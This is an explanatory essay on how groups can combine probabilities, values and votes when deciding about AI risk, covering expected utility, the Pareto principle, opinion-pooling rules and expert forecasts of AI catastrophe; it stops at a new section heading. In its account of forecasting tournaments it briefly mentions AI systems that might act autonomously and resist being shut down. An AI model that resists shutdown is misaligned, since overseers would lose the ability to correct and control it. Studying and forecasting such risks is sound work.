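# Combining Probabilities, Values and Votes in Group Decisions about AI Risk: Pooling Impossibility Theorems and Mongin's Paradox

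## What a group has to combine when it decides about AI risk

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgements into collective decisions. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, and it took off in the twentieth century with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked which ways of combining preferences could satisfy several plausible conditions at once. One part of the field deals with decisions under uncertainty, where members may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want, and a method for combining their views has to handle both.

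The board of an AI company has to choose whether to release a new system, and a group of governments may have to choose whether anyone should build one. Each group has to make a single decision even though its members disagree. Some members will think a catastrophe very unlikely, while others will think it about as likely as not. They will also differ on how bad the possible outcomes would be, for instance on how to weigh a decade of lost medical progress against a small chance of human extinction.

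### One person's decision

The theory of group choice uses tools from the theory of individual choice, so this section begins with a director who decides alone. Her possible acts are to build an AI system now, to build it under a licence that requires outside inspection and limits on use, or to delay. What happens next depends on whether people could keep the finished system under control, which she does not know. Each way the uncertain facts could turn out is a state (some authors write "world"), and exactly one state is true. An act and a state together determine an outcome.

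The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes states as things outside the decision-maker's control. So "an AI catastrophe happens" cannot be a state in the director's problem, because whether it happens depends partly on what she does. People who quote a single probability of AI catastrophe often combine a judgement about the technology with a forecast of what companies and governments will do with it. A group that wants to use such a number for its own decision has to separate the two.

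The director assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good she judges it to be. She also assigns each state a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the system is uncontrollable.

| Act | Controllable (0.7) | Uncontrollable (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | full benefits: 10 | catastrophe: −20 | 1 |
| License | smaller benefits: 6 | contained accident: −4 | 3 |
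| Delay | no change: 0 | no change: 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over all states s of P(s) × U(outcome of the act in s)

Building now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. Licensing has 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3, and delay has 0. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the act with the highest figure, which is licensing.

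Her choice depends on both her probabilities and her utilities. If p is her probability that the system is uncontrollable, building has an expected utility of 10 − 30p and licensing has 6 − 10p. She should build if p is below 0.2, license if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and delay if it is higher. Directors with identical utilities can therefore prefer three different options if their probabilities differ. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If she valued the smaller benefits at 2 instead of 6, she would still rank all the outcomes the same way, but the expected utility of licensing would fall to 0.2 and building would become her best option.

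The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling all of the director's utilities, or adding 5 to each, changes none of her choices. But doubling them would double her influence on any average that included them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can't assume that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10. Groups that average utilities therefore need a convention for lining up the scales. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The group example below instead sets delay at 0 and full benefits at 10 for everyone. Choosing either convention amounts to deciding how much weight each member gets.

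### The Pareto principle

If every member of a board prefers licensing to building, it would be strange for the board to build. The weak Pareto principle rules this out by requiring the group to strictly prefer one act to another whenever every member does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, states the strong form in two parts. If all the members are indifferent between two acts, the group must be indifferent as well. If nobody prefers the second act and at least one member strictly prefers the first, the group must strictly prefer the first. So if one director strictly prefers licensing to delay and all her colleagues are indifferent, the board must strictly prefer licensing.

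The principle is hard to deny partly because it applies only when nobody objects. Mongin, who goes on to attack it, grants that it looks unobjectionable when read politically, because democratic politics has difficulty with disagreement among citizens, not with agreement. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, calls it a fundamental requirement for the analysis of markets and welfare. Another reason is what a group might do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of rules that violate the principle but meet the rest of Arrow's conditions. One follows a ranking fixed in advance, whatever the members think. The other always does the opposite of what one particular member wants.

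The Pareto principle concerns preferences, though, and a vote can be unanimous when preferences are not. Mongin points out that a candidate can win every vote even though some electors would have preferred someone else. Similarly, if half the directors on a board want to build and half want to delay, they may all vote for a licence as the best compromise available. No act is then everyone's favourite, and the Pareto principle doesn't rank the licence above the alternatives.

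### Probabilities and utilities, expected utilities, or verdicts

When members disagree, the Pareto principle doesn't determine a choice, so the group needs a way to combine their views. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose a board of three can choose only between building and delay, and delay is worth 0 to every member.

| Member | Probability that the system is uncontrollable | Utility of full benefits | Utility of catastrophe | Expected utility of building |
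|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.1 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Cora | 0.7 | 10 | −40 | −25 |

The board could use ex post aggregation, averaging the probabilities and the utilities separately and then choosing as a single person with those averages would. The average probability that the system is uncontrollable is 0.3 and the average utility of catastrophe is −20, the same as the lone director's numbers above. Building therefore has an expected utility of 1, and the board builds.

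The board could also average the members' expected utilities, shown in the last column, without first combining their probabilities and utilities separately. This is called ex ante aggregation. The average is (8 + 8 − 25)/3 = −3, so the board delays.

The members could also vote. Each reports a verdict, a final judgement on which act to take, and the board decides by two votes to one to build.

The two kinds of averaging disagree because Cora thinks catastrophe is both likely and very bad, and only one of them multiplies her probability by her own utility. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28. Ada and Ben each have an expected loss of 1, so the average expected loss is 10. Separate averaging takes the group's average probability and average utility before multiplying, which gives 0.3 × 20 = 6. The vote takes no account of how strongly anyone feels. If Cora put catastrophe at −55, the ex post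 figure for building would drop to −0.5 and that method would favour delay, but the vote would still be two to one for building.

Each method has advantages. Ex post aggregation treats the group as the theory treats a person, with one set of beliefs and one set of values. It also permits a division of labour in which engineers supply the probabilities and a board or parliament supplies the values. And some groups need a probability as well as a decision. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine a company board whose product has injured people, and which is liable if its corporate degree of belief that this would happen was above some threshold. A court would need to know what the board believed, which a vote alone would not show.

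As long as every member has positive weight, ex ante aggregation can never go against a unanimous preference, because an average must rise when every number in it rises. However, it may not produce a single probability that explains the choice. Voting requires the least from members, who don't have to produce any numbers or agree on how to line up their utility scales, but it discards most of what they know. The philosophical paper *Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation* (2003) considers the two averaging methods for a group that wants to be a rational agent in its own right, and reports that formal results have revealed problematic implications for both.

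### What a pooled opinion is for

A group needs a pooling rule to combine its members' probabilities into a single probability assignment. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe a climate panel whose three experts put the chance of more than one degree of warming in the next twenty years at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.5. They argue that whether this is the right answer depends on the status the panel wants its collective opinion to have.

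The panel may want an opinion that tracks the truth or reflects the evidence. Dietrich and List call this an epistemic justification, and it favours giving more weight to the more competent experts. The panel may instead want an opinion that represents its members fairly. This procedural justification may call for equal weights even when some members plainly know more than others.

A rule can serve one of these two aims well and the other very badly. A dictatorship, under which the group's beliefs always equal those of one fixed member, is a hopeless way to summarise a group's opinions fairly. Yet Elkin and Pettigrew describe an intelligence organisation whose head sees every report while each officer sees only some. If they all started from the same probabilities, it seems fine to take the head's opinion as the group's. Similarly, an AI company might have one engineer who has read all the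 test results and directors who have each read a part. If the board must tell a regulator how dangerous its system is, the engineer's estimate may be the best one to send. A council of governments bound by a treaty is less likely to accept one delegate's estimate on the grounds that the delegate has seen all the evidence.

Dietrich and List conclude that weighted averaging can have a procedural justification but not an epistemic one, and that truth-seeking groups should use other rules, depending on whether members share their information. The best method may therefore depend on what the group wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for voting, separating procedural arguments for majority rule from arguments that majorities tend to be right, for instance when an expert panel judges whether a technology is safe. A group that wants accuracy also needs some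 evidence of who is more accurate, which is hard to get for an event without precedent.

Dietrich and List also distinguish a compromise from a consensus. In a compromise, the members keep their own opinions and use the pooled one only when they act or speak for the group. Cora would keep her own probability of 0.7 but use 0.3 when acting for the board. In a consensus, the members adopt the pooled opinion as their own, so Cora would come to believe 0.3 herself.

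Philosophers disagree about whether a person should change her belief when she learns that someone else disagrees. Elkin and Pettigrew retell an example from David Christensen, in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 each. If they are equally good at arithmetic and have seen the same bill, Christensen argues, each should lose confidence and give the other's answer equal credence. Thomas Kelly's early work defended keeping one's original belief, at least where the reasoning behind it was sound. Both positions concern people with the same evidence and ability, which directors of an AI company seldom have. It is therefore more realistic to expect a board to compromise, which leaves the underlying disagreement unresolved. This matters because, as Dietrich notes, the members' preferences can be combined when their beliefs are identical.

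### Two problems

One difficulty concerns probabilities alone. It seems reasonable that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that the group should reach the same probabilities whether shared evidence is learned before or after pooling. No pooling rule meets all such demands except one that copies a single member's probabilities, and Elkin and Pettigrew warn that in choosing a rule "one can very rarely have it all".

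The other difficulty is that a group can overrule its own unanimous members if it pools their beliefs and values separately. Dietrich gives the case of two gentlemen who both prefer to fight a duel, each 85% sure that he would win. If the pair average their probabilities and average their utilities, the result favours not fighting. In the same way, a board could build a system that every director would rather delay. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group which forms its beliefs and values separately, and never overrides unanimity, must take its beliefs from a single member. Mongin later showed that the conflict extends to any group that tries to maximise expected utility while its members differ in both beliefs and values.

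## How far estimates of AI risk diverge and why

Ada, Ben and Cora's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.7, differ by a factor of seven. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Such statements reach the news partly because they are striking, so surveys that ask many people the same question give a better idea of the probabilities a pooling rule would have to combine.

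### Recent surveys

The most detailed recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. About once a month, the institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

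In May and June 2026 the panel considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

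| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a director accepts both figures for 2100 and thinks the two scenarios are the only possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If she gives it a 90% chance, her overall probability is 9.2%. So two directors could agree completely about how dangerous rapid progress would be and still report probabilities that differ by a factor of about three. A board whose decision affects the pace of progress would do better to look at the two conditional figures than at the overall probability.

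The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, so a group's collective opinion would depend heavily on which of the two it adopted.

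Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried researchers may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the headline figure, though it can't show what the 85% who did not take part believe.

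### Attempts to close the gap

If people disagree because they have not heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, but few participants changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

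The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, called an adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, debate and forecast together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term.

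The participants forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Because this definition covers more than extinction, the results are not extinction probabilities. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

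One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that AI systems could act autonomously and resist being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would remain after anything the participants expected to learn this decade.

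### What the gap consists of

Estimates diverge partly because they define the event differently. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*, the economist Ezra Karger explains that the tournament asked about both extinction and catastrophes killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For AI, the experts' median rose from 3% for extinction to 12% for the wider event, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 2.13%. Other surveys use much lower thresholds. A panel of 272 experts convened by two groups at MIT counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely, as IDM reported in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Averaging their answers with an extinction forecast would not give the probability of any event, so a group has to agree on the event before it pools its estimates.

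But a shared definition doesn't remove the gap. The adversarial collaboration also asked participants for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Compared with their estimates for existential catastrophe, the two groups were closer by ratio (32 rather than about 170) but further apart by difference (31 percentage points rather than 20). Pooling rules differ in which of these measures they reflect.

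Estimates may also diverge because some people have private evidence. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may have seen test results that nobody outside has seen. How a group should respond depends on whether its members' evidence overlaps. Two advisers might both start at 10% and each move to 20% after studying a test result. If they studied the same result, the group should stay at 20%. If they studied two independent results, the group has more evidence than either adviser. Each result multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, and applying that factor twice gives a probability of 36%. A plain average is 20% in both cases.

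The adversarial collaboration suggests that private evidence explains little of the public dispute over AI. Its participants spent weeks sharing what they knew, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they interpreted the same material differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. These starting points led to different views on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society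 would respond.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad effects, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing.

Field found a similar division in a survey of 111 AI experts. One cluster of respondents regarded AI as a controllable tool, and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might seek them out. The sample was small, and only about 10% of those invited replied.

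Kestin and Soares compared 89 people's estimates of the risk before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Soares was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other settings. Still, the arguments seem to raise the estimates of people who are new to them and to have little further effect on people who already know them.

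If most of the evidence is shared, the opinions of ten worried experts are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and a rule that multiplied their probabilities together would exaggerate what the group knows. It is also unclear whom the group should trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. A group that wanted to weight its members by accuracy could not use that result to choose between the two camps.

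### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the judgements in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

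Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't rely on track records to identify who forecasts rare events well. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, and a second does the same but never reports less than 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two would score almost identically on everyday questions, and it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Pooling forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same biases, because averaging cancels only errors in opposite directions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the shared bias is towards overestimating the risk, since people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study or forecast it.

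They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI development have the burden of justifying their risk estimates. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

AI Impacts gives a good reply: governments cannot avoid guessing. Rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how large its benefits and harms will be, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. If the lone director in the previous section builds without naming a probability, she still acts as if the chance of an uncontrollable system were below 0.2. None of her options was best at every probability, so a policy that suits all estimates may not exist.

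Narayanan and Kapoor maintain both that nobody can estimate the risk from AI and that restricting AI development would increase it. In a related objection, a reader of their essay said it is hard to see how they can be confident of the second claim if the first is true.

The critique is valid against false precision. AI Impacts itself says that the researchers' answers are rough estimates and no basis for acting on exact numbers. A group that used a survey's 5% in an expected utility calculation would be ignoring that advice, and might do better with a range of probabilities, as a later section explains. The demand for public justification is also sound, although it applies much more to governments than to a company's board. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to companies using such forecasts.

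### Disagreement about values

A gap in probabilities matters only if it changes what people would do, and that depends on their utilities. If delay is worth 0, building has positive expected utility as long as catastrophe is less than (1 − p)/p times as bad as the benefits are good, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This limit is 4 times for a concerned participant who puts p at 20% and about 830 times for a sceptic who puts it at 0.12%. If both think catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the benefits are good, the sceptic builds and the concerned participant delays, but at 1,000 times both delay. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned this way. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high.

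Delay also has downsides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the LEAP experts' median forecasts from the summer of 2026. They expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. They expect American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. But they expect life satisfaction to barely change in either case. Two directors could accept all of these forecasts and still disagree about how bad it would be to wait, if one cares mainly about years of life and the other about life satisfaction.

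Opinion polls show that many people would accept some delay. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In September, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". His argument concerns defeat by China, an outcome that the people surveyed may hardly have considered.

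These answers are closer to verdicts than to utilities. Someone may want to slow AI down because she thinks catastrophe likely, or because she thinks it unlikely but would accept almost no risk of it, and her answer doesn't show which. Surveys of expected benefits have the same limitation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. But "positive" combines a forecast with a judgement of how good the outcome would be. To isolate values, a survey would have to fix the probabilities and measure how much risk people would accept for a stated benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines this trade-off for an imaginary planner, who must decide what chance of doom to tolerate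 in return for faster economic growth.

Beliefs and wishes also tend to go together. In Field's survey, the experts who saw AI as a controllable tool generally wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. Their beliefs alone could explain these wishes. But if the people who think catastrophe most likely also think it would be worst, real groups resemble the board with Cora on it, and averaging beliefs and values separately will understate their average expected loss.

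## Rules for pooling probabilities

Suppose two advisers must give their government a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. One thinks it is 0.1% and the other 25%, roughly the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. Three well-known pooling rules combine these estimates into probabilities ranging from 0.03% to 12.6%.

### Three formulas

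Linear pooling is a weighted arithmetic average. If P₁ to Pₙ are the members' probabilities for an event A, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that sum to one (none of them negative), the group's probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

With equal weights, the average of the advisers' estimates is (0.1% + 25%)/2 = 12.55%. Nearly all of this comes from the second adviser. If the first changed her estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the average would only fall to 12.50%.

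Geometric pooling multiplies where linear pooling adds. Dietrich and List set it out in two steps. The group first multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, after raising each one to the power of that member's weight. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

The constant c makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. For two members with equal weights, the first step is to take the square root of the product of their probabilities for each outcome. This gives √(0.001 × 0.25) = 0.0158 for catastrophe and √(0.999 × 0.75) = 0.8656 for no catastrophe. These sum to 0.8814, and dividing 0.0158 by that total gives a pooled probability of catastrophe of 1.8%.

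On a yes-or-no question there is a shorter route through the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Dividing the pooled probability of catastrophe by the pooled probability of no catastrophe cancels c and leaves

pooled odds = √(P₁P₂) / √((1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)) = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

So equal-weight geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the members' odds. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives this identity for any number of members and notes that averaging the log odds is equivalent. The advisers' odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Their product is 1 to 2,997, and its square root is about 1 to 55, or 1.8% as before.

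The geometric rule is sensitive to proportional changes in probabilities. If the first adviser lowered her probability from 0.1% to 0.01%, the pooled figure would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. If she lowered it to zero, the pooled figure would also be zero, unless the other adviser was certain of catastrophe. In that case, both states would get zero in the first step, and rescaling could not make them sum to one. Dietrich and List avoid this failure by applying the rule only when every member gives every state a positive probability.

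Multiplicative pooling leaves out the roots. The group multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, multiplies again by a fixed correction P₀, and rescales:

P(s) = c × P₀(s) × P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₙ(s)

The correction is there because of what the members believed before they got their own evidence. Suppose both advisers started from the same probability of catastrophe, π, called a shared prior. Each adviser's odds already include the prior odds, so their product includes them twice, and the group has to divide them out once. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the result for two members:

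pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

If the shared prior was 50%, the correction is 1 and the pooled odds are 1 to 2,997, a probability of 0.03%. If the prior was 1%, the correction is 99 and the pooled odds are about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%.

The prior makes a hundredfold difference because it is the starting point for working out what evidence each adviser saw. If both advisers started at 50%, the one now at 25% must have seen evidence against catastrophe, and the one now at 0.1% must have seen far stronger evidence against it. Their combined evidence makes catastrophe less likely than either adviser thinks. But if both started at 1%, the adviser now at 25% has seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 33, while the other has seen evidence that divided them by about 10. Together, this evidence raises the odds by a factor of about 3.3, from 1:99 to 1:30.

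| Rule | Pooled odds against catastrophe | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7 to 1 | 12.6% |
| Geometric | 55 to 1 | 1.8% |
| Multiplicative, shared prior of 50% | 2,997 to 1 | 0.03% |
| Multiplicative, shared prior of 1% | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |

The odds in the middle column equal (1 − p)/p, the threshold from the previous section. Delay is better than building if catastrophe is more than that many times as bad as the benefits are good. A government that thinks catastrophe is 20 times as bad would therefore delay under linear pooling and build under any of the other rules.

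For some questions the choice of rule makes no difference. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two members, the linear, geometric and even-prior multiplicative rules all give more than 50% exactly when the two estimates add up to more than 100%. Two members who only wanted to know whether catastrophe was more likely than not could therefore use any of these rules, but decisions about AI usually depend on much lower probabilities.

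### Shared and private evidence

Suppose every expert on a panel puts an event at 90%. Dietrich and List argue that if they all read the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, the group should stay at 90%, which is what both kinds of averaging give. If each expert instead had independent private evidence that raised a lower prior to 90%, the group should go above 90%. With three experts and an even prior, the pooled odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or about 99.9%.

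When members agree on the probability of a rare event, the pooled probability can be higher or lower than the one they agree on. Two members who both say 5% should together conclude 21.5% if they both started at 1%, and 0.3% if they both started at 50%. If they started at 5%, neither has learned anything, and the pooled probability stays at 5%.

Tammet and colleagues take an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg in which two test runs measure how often an AI model fails at a type of task. It fails 12 times out of 20 in one run and 18 out of 20 in the other, and each run produces a probability distribution over the true failure rate. Multiplying the two distributions (with a flat prior) gives the opinion that 30 failures out of 40 would justify, which is correct if the runs used different tasks. Geometric pooling gives the opinion that 15 out of 20 would justify, which has the same failure rate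 but less confidence. This is more cautious if the runs may have shared some tasks, because it doesn't count any task twice.

Linear pooling is exactly right for some ambiguous questions. A question about "Cambridge", for example, may refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the first and an 80% chance of being true of the second, and both readings are equally likely, its probability is the plain average, 55%. Dietrich and List deny that linear pooling has an epistemic justification, and this example doesn't refute them, since the two numbers are answers to different questions. But a group could treat two rival forecasts of AI risk the same way if it thought one of them was right and had no idea which.

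Expert opinion on AI mostly resembles the case of shared evidence, as the adversarial collaboration suggested. The collaboration's two camps also lacked the shared prior that the multiplicative formula corrects for. So a group pooling public expert opinion should average the probabilities, though it still has to choose between the two kinds of average.

People's evidence often overlaps only in part. Suppose two engineers start from even odds of some failure. A published report triples the odds for both of them, and each then runs a private test that triples the odds again, so both now say 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting the report once and each test once gives the right answer, which is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96.4%. Averaging their probabilities gives 90%, which leaves out one test. Multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%, because the report is counted twice. With ten engineers, it would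 be counted ten times.

The two reports of 90% don't show how much the engineers' evidence overlaps. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of what such reports can leave out. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. A player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two estimates is 50%. The multiplicative rule with the correct prior of one third gives 67%, because the two players' evidence is not independent. Members who can share their evidence should do so before they pool probabilities.

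### The dispute over averaging odds

Forecasters disagree about which average to use. The AI researcher Jaime Sevilla has recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because of an argument about the order of pooling and learning, which the next section explains. He also argues that the arithmetic mean makes poor use of what well-informed people know. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with good private information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

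Ord objects that this sensitivity leads to bad decisions. Suppose a group can take a certain 10 or a gamble that pays 500, and two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so the group should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, less than the certain 10. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that the group would refuse the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times bigger. Ord finds this crazy when one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

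The arithmetic mean does well here because expected utility rises in proportion to probability. The gamble is worth 50 by the first expert's estimate and 0.5 by the second's. The average is 25.25, which is also what the group gets by averaging the probabilities first. So if all the members have the same utilities, linear pooling ranks acts the same way as averaging their expected utilities with the same weights.

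That isn't true of every quantity a group might care about. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, which implies expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. Someone who gives the experts equal credence should expect it to last 505 years. If she instead averages the annual probabilities and applies 5.05% to every year, she gets 20 years. Her mistake is to hold the figure fixed, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. A group pooling annual probabilities of an AI catastrophe should likewise expect its figure to change over time, even if the only new evidence is that no catastrophe has happened.

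One reply to Ord is that careful forecasters would almost never disagree so much, and someone willing to bet at a billion to one presumably knows something. Ord answers that scientists often calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Ord's argument seems the better one for AI risk, where nobody can check whether a very low estimate reflects knowledge or overconfidence. It applies less to sceptics who have heard the other side's case at length and taken it into account.

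Sevilla accepts that the arithmetic mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but would keep the geometric mean for forecasters who have already weighed everything they know. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, this is the Cambridge case and the answer is 5.5%. If both have sensible but noisy views of the same evidence, the case for 3.2% is stronger. The AI dispute has features of both situations, because the two camps start from conflicting worldviews but many of their members have spent years hearing the other side.

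### Averaging over one's own uncertainty

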